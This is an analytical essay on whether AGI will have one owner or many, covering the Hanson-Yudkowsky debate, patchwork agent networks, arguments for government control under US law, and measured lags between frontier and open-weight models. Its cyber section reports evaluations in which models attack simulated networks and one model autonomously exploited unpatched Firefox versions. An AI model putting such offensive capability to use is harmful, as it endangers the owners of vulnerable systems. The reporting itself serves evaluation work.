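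In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson argued that humans came to dominate other apes because of culture. Language and free hands let people pass on what they learned, though the benefits grew slowly until there was enough knowledge to pass on. Chimpanzees could not copy this, so they gained nothing from it. On this account, humans did not need a hugely better brain design, and a rival AI company, unlike a chimpanzee, can copy what the leader does.

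His 2008 post *Shared AI Wins* applied the same reasoning to AI. New technologies begin in many incompatible forms and then converge on a few standards. Groups that share a standard can build on each other's improvements, and they usually beat a loner who starts from scratch. He thought an AI would need more particular knowledge than one small team could supply. He cited Douglas Lenat, who had written EURISKO, the program whose architecture Yudkowsky admired most. Lenat had concluded from EURISKO that the main obstacle was a shortage of knowledge and architecture mattered less.

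Language models partly support both men's views. Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and developers have since got much further that way than he allowed. But their raw data was an enormous quantity of human writing, which contained the knowledge he considered essential. He was right about standards, because AI companies did converge on similar designs and borrow each other's improvements. He was much less accurate about timing. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

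With general-purpose models, progress is also less gradual than he expected. Suppose a general system costs $90 billion to develop and then $1 billion to adapt to each new job. A company with $80 billion can automate nothing, while one with $100 billion can automate ten jobs. This jump is sudden, but it does not have to produce a single owner, since five companies could make it if each could raise the $90 billion.

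Hanson also doubted that a small advantage would win a whole market. In a live debate with him in June 2011, Yudkowsky brought up an analysis by Carl Shulman of computer emulations of human brains, which suggested that a company whose emulations ran 10% faster than anyone else's would soon have every customer. Hanson answered that products compete on many qualities at once, and that being twice as good at one of them is often not a big advantage. Yudkowsky conceded the point for real markets, which he said are inefficient. He mentioned a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the worst still took ten years to go out of business.

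By 2023 Hanson had reduced his case to three conditions for a runaway project. In *What are reasonable AI fears* he wrote that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies kept secret for long within one project are each quite rare. If each independently had a one-in-ten chance, all three would occur together one time in a thousand. A commenter replied that the first two probably go together, since an AI able to improve itself might both advance suddenly and get better at many things. If those two always occurred together, the chance of all three would rise to one in a hundred.

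### Close races and long training runs

A more recent argument against a single winner is that today's models run and train too slowly for a short lead to yield many extra generations. A large language model produces at most a few thousand tokens a second, because each token takes an enormous number of operations. That is far slower than the AI Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, which would think "at transistor speeds". Training a model's successor commonly takes three to six months, so a developer four months ahead might finish one extra generation, or none, before its rivals caught up. But a developer with a one-year lead and three-month training runs could finish four.

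Diminishing returns may slow the leader further. Scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the resources used to train it, are power laws. If error is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, each tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about 11%. This is weak evidence about an automated laboratory, because a small fall in error can bring a large gain in useful skill. Another argument is that AI has improved at a fairly steady percentage each year only because the field's money and staff were growing rapidly. Whether this implies a return to research below one depends on whether total research input grew faster than software capability. If both doubled every year, the return would be exactly one.

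Power supplies and chip factories would still take months or years to build. An AI that learned continuously, as people do, would weaken the argument from long training runs, because it could improve without waiting for a new run.

Rivals can also combine against a leader. Suppose the leader has three units of the resource that decides the contest, such as computing power or money, and each of four rivals has two. The leader can beat any one of them, but together they have eight. Competitors who see the lead growing have good reason to join forces early, as European states did against neighbours that grew too strong. The coalition fails if the leader can go from three units to thirty before the others agree on terms, so this argument depends on the claim that progress will be gradual.

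### A patchwork of specialised agents

These arguments all assume that somebody will build a system that is an AGI. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that general intelligence might first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which is an AGI alone. They call this a "patchwork AGI".

They give the example of a financial report. One agent takes the assignment and asks a second to find market news and company filings. A third extracts revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines their results into a report that no single agent could have written. If enough agents with enough different skills could find and pay each other, the network might be able to do most intellectual work. Shared communication standards for this already exist, including Anthropic's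 Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol.

Tomašev and colleagues give an economic reason for expecting such a network. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for "routers", programs that send each task to a suitable agent. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks, a frontier model costs $1 per task, and a small model can do 950 of them for a cent each. Using the frontier model for everything would cost $1,000, while a router that sent those 950 tasks to the small model would cut the bill to $59.50.

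Of that $59.50, however, $50 still goes to the frontier provider, so the small models earn 16% of the money for doing 95% of the tasks. A patchwork could therefore spread the work much more widely than the income, and whoever owned the router or the one indispensable agent might have a great deal of control. The agents might also be copies of a single base model, which Tomašev and colleagues count as an advantage because copies could coordinate more easily. Such a network could have thousands of operators who all depended on one developer.

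A patchwork AGI, made up of many agents, might have no clear first owner. Tomašev and colleagues think it could emerge gradually and that people might not recognise it at once. To detect it, they propose tracking whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. People could be part of it too, if the agents set the goals and hired humans for physical jobs or narrow expert work.

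Singer and Garzino Demo also expect groups to beat a single model, but because a varied group tries more approaches and is less likely to settle too early on a wrong one. For decades most doctors believed that stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, but the few researchers who kept working on bacteria turned out to be right. One company could assemble a varied team of AIs, so this advantage does not require many owners. But if a laboratory used a million copies of one model, they might all overlook something that rivals with different models found.

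### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and they distinguish between inventing methods, developing products and adopting them. Adoption is only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. For example, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their factories around them.

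Slow adoption supports the case for many owners because it delays the money or power a developer can gain from a technical lead. If a company is one year ahead and its customers need ten years to reorganise, competitors will have similar products for most of that time. This argument is weaker for a developer that uses its best AI mainly for its own research, since that developer doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt the technology.

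Tomašev and colleagues expect a similar delay for their network of agents. They cite the "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity first falls while firms pay to reorganise, then rises strongly. The network will stay sparse as long as connecting agents is expensive. If common standards made it almost free, adoption could speed up suddenly.

### If very many people can build AGI

In the extreme case of diffusion, small teams or even individuals could build AGI. Bergal described this case in 2020, extrapolating from the fact that small teams could then often reproduce a large company's results with far fewer resources. She was particularly concerned that very many people might be able to build unsafe AGI before anyone could build safe AGI. She thought this more likely if progress depended more on software than on computing power, if individuals could soon afford much more computing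 power, and if organisations were bad at keeping software secret.

The hardware for frontier training has since become enormously expensive, which keeps the number of builders small. But the cost of matching a given capability falls over time, so her scenario could still happen later. If a company trained the first AGI for $10 billion and the cost of matching it then fell 3.6-fold a year, that cost would reach $10 million after about five and a half years and $100,000 after about nine.

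Open weights could shorten that delay to almost nothing. If even one developer published the weights of its AGI, anyone with enough chips to run it would have an AGI too, including people who could never have built one.

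## The case that governments will take control

A government would have strong reasons to stop AGI from spreading to anyone with enough chips. It would also have reasons to act if one company kept AGI to itself. People who predict government control think officials leave AI companies alone only because they don't yet take AGI seriously. They expect officials to treat AGI more like a weapon than a product once they do take it seriously.

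### Why a state would want control

AGI could help to plan military operations, design weapons and break into an enemy's computers. An army that rents such a system risks the supplier refusing some of its requests. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a dispute of this kind from early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

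Officials may also fear that a rival state will steal the technology. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States might set up and secure a national project, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier AI company. A company would struggle to protect itself against a foreign intelligence service without its own government's help.

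Governments could see the companies themselves as a threat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the head of a private company with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government. Employees could not prevent this by refusing to help, because AI would already be doing most of their work.

A serious accident might persuade officials who otherwise doubt that governments should take control. Companies in a close race may be unable to slow down for safety, since any company that did would lose ground to the others. A government in charge of all of them could order a delay.

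Voters who lose their jobs to AI may also demand a share of the gains. According to the news site Futurism, Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, warned that AI companies would bring nationalisation on themselves if they took everyone's white-collar jobs and refused to help the military.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

The best-known prediction of a government takeover comes from *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also thought a government project was the best of several bad options.

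He expected officials to act late and then very quickly. As AI improved, scientists, executives and officials would gradually agree that AGI was close. A frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading companies, would force a decision. He compared this to March 2020, when the United States went from playing down Covid to shutting down within weeks, and Congress approved emergency spending worth more than 10% of GDP.

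Aschenbrenner imagined the companies merging more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, so the government would not need to nationalise them outright. It would deal with them much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing. Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the danger had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. Their shareholders might therefore still earn a great deal.

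*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that by 21 May 2026 the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided the trillions, and the government had not used its emergency production powers to start such a project. The deadline is still more than a year away. A bigger problem is that "some form of" government project could mean almost anything. If a large defence contract counts, the prediction is fairly safe, but we learn little from it about who would control AGI.

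### The arguments of 2026

In early 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had long seemed to him that it might be better if AGI were a government project. The technology journalist Casey Newton, quoted in Futurism, thought Altman did not want the government to nationalise AI companies, at least for now. Even so, the remark suggests that the idea has some support inside the AI industry.

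In May, Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singapore bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former International Monetary Fund economist, argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. *Who should own AI?*, a reply in The Business Times, summarises their case. Nuclear technology can supply electricity or destroy cities, so states control it and inspect each other's facilities. Baig and Annett think advanced AI carries a comparable risk, since it could help someone attack a power grid or design a lethal pathogen. They also worry that a few companies will turn economic power into political power. And they think the public deserves part of the profits, because public money paid for much of the underlying research and people everywhere produced the training data.

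The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes the case from the left in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few very rich men, and asks whether they or the public will rule. He points to an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman says outsiders can't see into the companies, so they can't tell whether such people are building something that could cause extinction or exaggerating to raise the share price. He wants the government to seize the companies and pay their owners nothing, whereas France paid heavily for the industries it nationalised in the 1980s.

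A government might also take over because the companies were failing. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that frontier models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months and compete with free models that are only slightly worse. If investors gave up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders would have the government turn the companies' research teams into national laboratories and run their data centres like public water or electricity suppliers. They consider AGI a fanciful goal, so their proposal doesn't depend on anyone building it.

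### Forms of control

These reasons call for different amounts of control. A government worried about theft could impose security rules, and one that wanted money could raise taxes. Fear of private power is the strongest reason for taking command away from a company altogether. The table lists forms of control roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of control | What the government gains | What the company keeps |
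|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | The influence of a large customer | The right to turn down the contract |
| Security rules | A say in staff vetting, data centres and access to weights | The choice of what to build and sell |
| Pre-release approval | The power to delay or block a model | Ownership, and income from approved models |
| Compelled supply | A product or service the company did not want to sell it | Ownership, payment and other customers |
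| Minority stake | Part of the profits, perhaps with votes or vetoes | Daily management |
| Merged national project | Command of the most capable system | Perhaps contracts and civilian sales |
| Full ownership | Every decision and all the income | Nothing, though its former owners may receive compensation |

The details can change which measure gives a government more control. A 5% stake without votes brings in money but almost no control, while an approval rule could keep a company's main product off the market for a year. A review may also be optional. In his order of 2 June 2026, President Trump asked companies to submit advanced models for 30 days before release but did not require it, according to Fortune (2026).

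Several weak forms of government control can add up to strong control. A company that depends on the government for chips, electricity and a third of its sales will find it hard to refuse a request, even if no law compels it to agree. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with measures like these, including subsidies, export controls and small ownership stakes, and that in this sense it has already begun. But this definition is so broad that it also covers most arms manufacturers and chipmakers, whose private owners still make most of the decisions.

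### What US law allows

The main American law for compelling companies to supply the government is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Its best-established power lets the government move its orders to the front of the queue. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Rozenshtein, a law professor, notes that these broader powers are largely untested and that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

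In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic. Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands Hegseth might have made. The first was for the existing Claude without the restrictions in Anthropic's contract. The Pentagon could argue that this changed only the terms of sale. Anthropic could answer that it sold no such product to anyone, and a regulation under the act normally lets companies reject orders for things they don't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the government had a slightly stronger argument.

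A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Courts are also sceptical when officials claim vast powers under unclear laws, and Anthropic might argue that forced retraining violated its freedom of speech. But a company may give in before any court decides. Lawfare reported that within days the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act and moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead.

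The DPA could support a much larger takeover. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests the government might compel companies to work for a single national project and take control of the supplies that everyone else needs. That could amount to a ban on training frontier models outside the project, even though shareholders would still own the companies.

Ackerman also names the DPA as the means of seizing the companies, but the act no longer gives the government that power. The original act let the government requisition property, and Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Most of the remaining powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) described a bill to extend them for five years. *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production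 Act* (2026), a notice the law firm Akin published in late October, covers the act's use for petroleum production, which suggests that the act was still in force.

The steel seizure case limits a president's power to seize an AI company without a law authorising it. In 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the mills sued, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* recounts. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Congress could still pass a law authorising a takeover.

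If the US government took over an AI company, it would have to pay the owners, because the Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without "just compensation". In June 2026 the law professor Ilya Somin applied this rule to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to take half the stock of the largest AI companies. His post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that taking half of a company is still a taking, even if Congress calls it a tax. The Supreme Court once found a taking even when a New York landlord had to give up only a small piece of roof for a cable box.

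Compensating the owners for half of a $1 trillion company would cost $500 billion, two and a half times the $200 billion research budget that Schneier and Nathan Sanders say Congress manages. The price would be highest when investors expected the company to build AGI, which is also when a government would have the most reason to want it. A company that had collapsed, as in Schneier and Sanders's proposal, would cost far less.

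These rules make pressure more attractive than seizure. Somin thinks that using subsidies or regulatory threats to obtain shares would also raise legal objections, but would be less obviously unconstitutional. Aschenbrenner's "voluntary" merger would also avoid much of the legal difficulty, since owners who agree to a deal can't easily claim that the government took their property.

The law may also matter less in an emergency. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard, 2026), by a former engineer at a frontier AI company, assumes that a sufficiently determined government can change whatever rules stand in its way. That is plausible if Congress agrees with the president. If it doesn't, a company could ask a court to block an order within days, and a few months' delay could matter a great deal during rapid AI progress.

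### The Manhattan Project comparison

Aschenbrenner compares his government project with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a similar project for AGI, according to *America's Superintelligence Project*.

The US government took more than two years to commit fully to building an atomic bomb. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for research funding and then received only $6,000. The government did not begin a full-scale effort until December 1941. The absence of a government AGI project in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that there won't be one in 2028.

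The comparison also fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that companies would do much of the work. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb, while the government owned the site and decided how to use the plutonium. Aschenbrenner's version would give companies a larger role than DuPont had. He points out that the government has never let a private company possess a finished nuclear weapon.

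But nobody was selling atomic energy in 1941, so the government had no existing business to take over. AI companies already have shareholders and millions of customers. If the government moved their best researchers to a secret site, it would disrupt products that people use every day, and foreign customers might switch to Chinese models.

The Manhattan Project also shows that government security can fail. Soviet spies worked inside its main laboratory at Los Alamos, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb of very similar design in 1949. A government might still protect AI models better than a company could, but the Manhattan Project is weak evidence for this.

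The most common objection is that uranium is a physical substance and software isn't. The Business Times' reply to Baig and Annett argues that a state can fence a reactor and inspect an enrichment plant, while AI has already spread to universities and millions of laptops. This is convincing for models people have already downloaded but much weaker for the next generation, because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and a large supply of electricity, which a government can find and shut off. The reply accepts that the nuclear comparison is strongest for frontier models and argues that the state should "hold the keys" to the few most dangerous systems.

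### Why governments might stop short

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, argues in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that state control would damage innovation. Companies discover what works by trying different products and losing money on the bad ones. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. Thierer opposes both outright ownership and "soft" nationalisation through stakes and profit-sharing, and prefers broad taxes and general regulations. Somin adds that a government monopoly would concentrate power in politicians' hands, and advises people never to give a government powers they would not want their opponents to use.

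These are good reasons for a government to hold back, but they may not stop one that feels threatened. States have often accepted waste and slower innovation to control a weapon. Thierer's argument is more convincing as a forecast if officials believe that a takeover would make them lose the race with China.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, challenges the forecast by answering three arguments that all Western AGI development must end up in a single project.

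One argument for a single developer is that training will become too expensive for more than one. Forethought replies that several can survive if the revenue is large enough. Suppose training an AGI costs $100 billion and the whole market brings in $250 billion. Two developers with equal shares would earn $125 billion each and cover their costs, while three would earn about $83 billion each and lose money. High costs would reduce the number of developers but not necessarily to one, although price competition could shrink the total revenue.

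Another argument is that the leading company will automate its research and gain a decisive advantage. Forethought thinks governments could prevent this by supervising the company and making it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best. These measures would keep several companies in business, but only a government with great authority over the leader could enforce them.

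The last argument is that national security will force the government to get involved. Forethought agrees that the government will want to be heavily involved, but points out that it could work through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* similarly finds Aschenbrenner's premises about AI progress and military competition believable, but doesn't accept that they lead to a state takeover of AI research.

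### Forecasts and their wording

Published forecasts often put the chance of a takeover in words instead of percentages:

- Aschenbrenner, June 2024: "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project".
- Forethought, December 2024: "while we still think that centralization is plausible, we don't think that it's inevitable".
- Altman, early 2026, in Futurism: "it doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".
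- Kalash, July 2026: "That is unlikely in most democracies".

These four sources disagree less than they seem to, because they describe different events. Aschenbrenner predicts a project that private companies might still partly own, Forethought discusses a single Western project, Altman was talking about nationalisation, and Kalash means the outright seizure of a company such as OpenAI. A joint venture between the government and two or three companies could prove Aschenbrenner right without contradicting the others.

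### More than one government

AGI could still have more than one owner if governments took control. If the United States and China each took over their own AI companies, two states would hold AGI and each could check the other. Other governments could follow. Kalash describes India, the European Union, Britain and the Gulf states backing AI with public money or state support so that they don't depend entirely on foreign suppliers. The world would be multipolar even if nobody within those countries could challenge their government's AI.

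Aschenbrenner wants a more concentrated outcome. Under his plan, a US-led coalition of democracies would pool its chips and scientists, then offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they gave up their own projects. He would also use superintelligence to stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from threatening the world with weapons developed with AI. If every other state accepted those terms, or could not resist them, the result would be unipolar. China would have the most reason to refuse, and if it did, the plan would depend on how far ahead the coalition was.

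## How far ahead the leading developers are

A company with a lead of several years could hope to shut out its rivals, and a government that took over the company would inherit the lead. The leads that outsiders measured in 2026 were much shorter. Among American developers, a new company usually takes the top position within about two months, and the best open-weight models are roughly three to seven months behind. These figures cover only models that outsiders could test.

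### One scale for many tests

A benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, stops being useful once the best models score close to 100%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with this by combining benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which included 41 of them in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index can compare two models that have no benchmark in common by using other models that have results on both models' benchmarks.

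Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the calculation, which comes from educational testing. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 140 should score about 25% and a model at 150 about 72%. Models at 169 and 174 would both score above 99%, so only harder tests could separate them.

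Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A point is meaningful only as one-twentieth of the capability gap between those two models, which came out about 14 months apart.

The scores also change after publication. Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra 166 when OpenAI released it in September 2026 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), but by late October the figure was 169. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so this three-point revision equals more than two months of progress. Google DeepMind, which the index ranks, funded the paper behind the method, although Epoch runs the index independently.

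### Changes at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead had changed hands 17 times by mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the second-longest lead, just over three months.

All of those leaders came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, according to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*. The frequent changes are good evidence that none of the three has a lasting lead, but they don't show that the leading group is growing. Many other models trail the leaders. The same post counts 180 models that are better than GPT-4 was at its release, including nineteen that can run on a phone.

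Some changes in the lead may be little more than measurement error. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in late October GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 169, with GPT-6.1 Sol at 168 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Epoch has since changed its statistical method to estimate the chance that one model is better than another, and it gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5. The order also depends on the subject. In September, Lee found Astra ahead in mathematics but three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

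Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic took a clearer lead on 9 November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Its five-point lead over Astra equals about four months of progress at the usual rate, but it came out only about two months after Astra. The score was above the trend, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later.

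### How far behind the followers are

A lag is the time between a leading model first reaching some level of capability and a follower reaching it. Its length depends on which followers and which tests researchers choose. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the general index to compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI used the same index to compare Chinese models with American ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the index built from cybersecurity tests.

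The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka counted how many days individual models took to match earlier frontier scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Followers | Period or date | Lag | Source |
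|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general | To October 2025 | 3 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| Open-weight models, general | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight models, cyber | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
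| Open-weight models, cyber | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models, cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Chinese models, general | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The table shows no steady trend. On the general index, the open-weight lag grew slightly between 2025 and 2026, while AISI found that the cyber lag had shrunk. The Chinese average covers a longer period than the others. By spring 2026 the best Chinese model in Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, was also the best open-weight one, so the Chinese and open-weight lags were then nearly the same thing.

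### Four months in index points

At 15 points a year, a four-month lag should mean a gap of five points. Edwards and Emberson measured an average gap of eight, which would take more than six months to close at that rate. They compare the eight-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The lag in months and the gap in points differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's published model scores when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. Closed models had passed that level five months earlier, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. By April the best closed model in the data was GPT-5.4 Pro, about six points ahead of Kimi. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to almost eight points but did not change the lag in months.

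Both numbers are uncertain. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.4 Pro's score. The four-month lag is a reasonable summary of many such comparisons, but it describes individual pairs of models poorly.

### The cyber tests

AISI's figure is based on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from technical novice to expert. Each task needs a particular skill, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a code, and a model gets five attempts at it. On these tasks GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

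The other kind is a simulated network in which the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need around 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months before it. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

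AISI warns that its cyber results don't show the lag in other fields or predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the large jumps that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, The Decoder reported. In October the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3, scored 160, still below the 165 that Mythos Preview had scored six months earlier. The best closed model had by then reached 171.

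The gap also seems to grow with the length and difficulty of the task. The testing company Vals had models break into simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report on the tests, a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model met 73%. In the harder of the two scenarios, where the attacker had to get from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. Long tasks are closer to what an AGI would do, so they may be the better guide to who is ahead.

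For some purposes, though, a follower doesn't have to catch up. Better models than GLM-5.3 existed, but when Epoch's researchers gave it the published security fixes for the Firefox browser, it worked out how to attack copies that did not have the fixes yet. Bogaart and colleagues report that it compromised six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human help.

### Evidence for spread: falling prices

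The price of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped quickly. One Useful Thing calculates that the cost of a correct answer on a set of graduate-level science questions has fallen from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises a report that found such prices are falling faster for AI than they did for any other transformative technology.

Followers often charge much less than leaders for similar work. At advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Leaders are cutting their prices. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $10 for Fable 5.1, according to TecAdmin. Competition may explain the cut, since a company with no close competitor would have less reason to make its best model cheaper, but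 lower running costs could also explain it.

A would-be competitor needs to know how much it costs to train a model that catches up, and Epoch's data on training computation allow a rough estimate. Each row below pairs a closed model with a later open-weight model with a similar score.

| Closed model | Open-weight model | Time between them | Follower's training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (142.2) | 3 months | About an eighth |
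| GPT-5 (150.0) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | Under 6 months | About an eleventh |
| Grok 4 (147.4) | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | Over 6 months | Just over a hundredth |

If better algorithms explained all of the second row, they would be cutting the computation needed by more than a hundredfold a year. Pilz and colleagues used a rate of about 2.5-fold a year for image recognition. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also estimates a rate of algorithmic improvement consistent with earlier work. The much larger ratios in the table must have other causes as well. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, so they may be badly wrong. Some leaders may have used far more computation than they needed, and some followers may have learned from the leaders' outputs.

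Even an eighth would be a large saving, which makes it easier to sustain several followers, though the same methods also help the leader.

### Evidence for concentration: chips and capital

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Most AI developers can't build on that scale and have to rent computing power, often from these companies.

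Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Google has its own supply of chips from Broadcom, which doubled its shipments in one quarter of 2026.

About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If developers in each country used only domestic chips, American developers would have about seven times as much computing power. Chinese developers' lag of several months looks small by comparison, which suggests that computing power gives less of a lead than its price implies, or that Chinese developers get much of theirs from outside China.

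Within the United States, huge spending may be necessary to stay near the frontier, but the biggest spender doesn't always have the best model. In September 2026 Epoch ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, but no model from xAI or Meta has ever led the index.

Chips may matter more after a model is finished than while it is being developed. Moonshot, for example, ran short of computing capacity for Kimi K3. A developer that is behind can match the leader's model and still be unable to serve as many customers.

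### Export controls

The US government tries to preserve this advantage by restricting exports of advanced chips to China, but the restrictions have gaps. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries' data centres without importing any.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule against such renting. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

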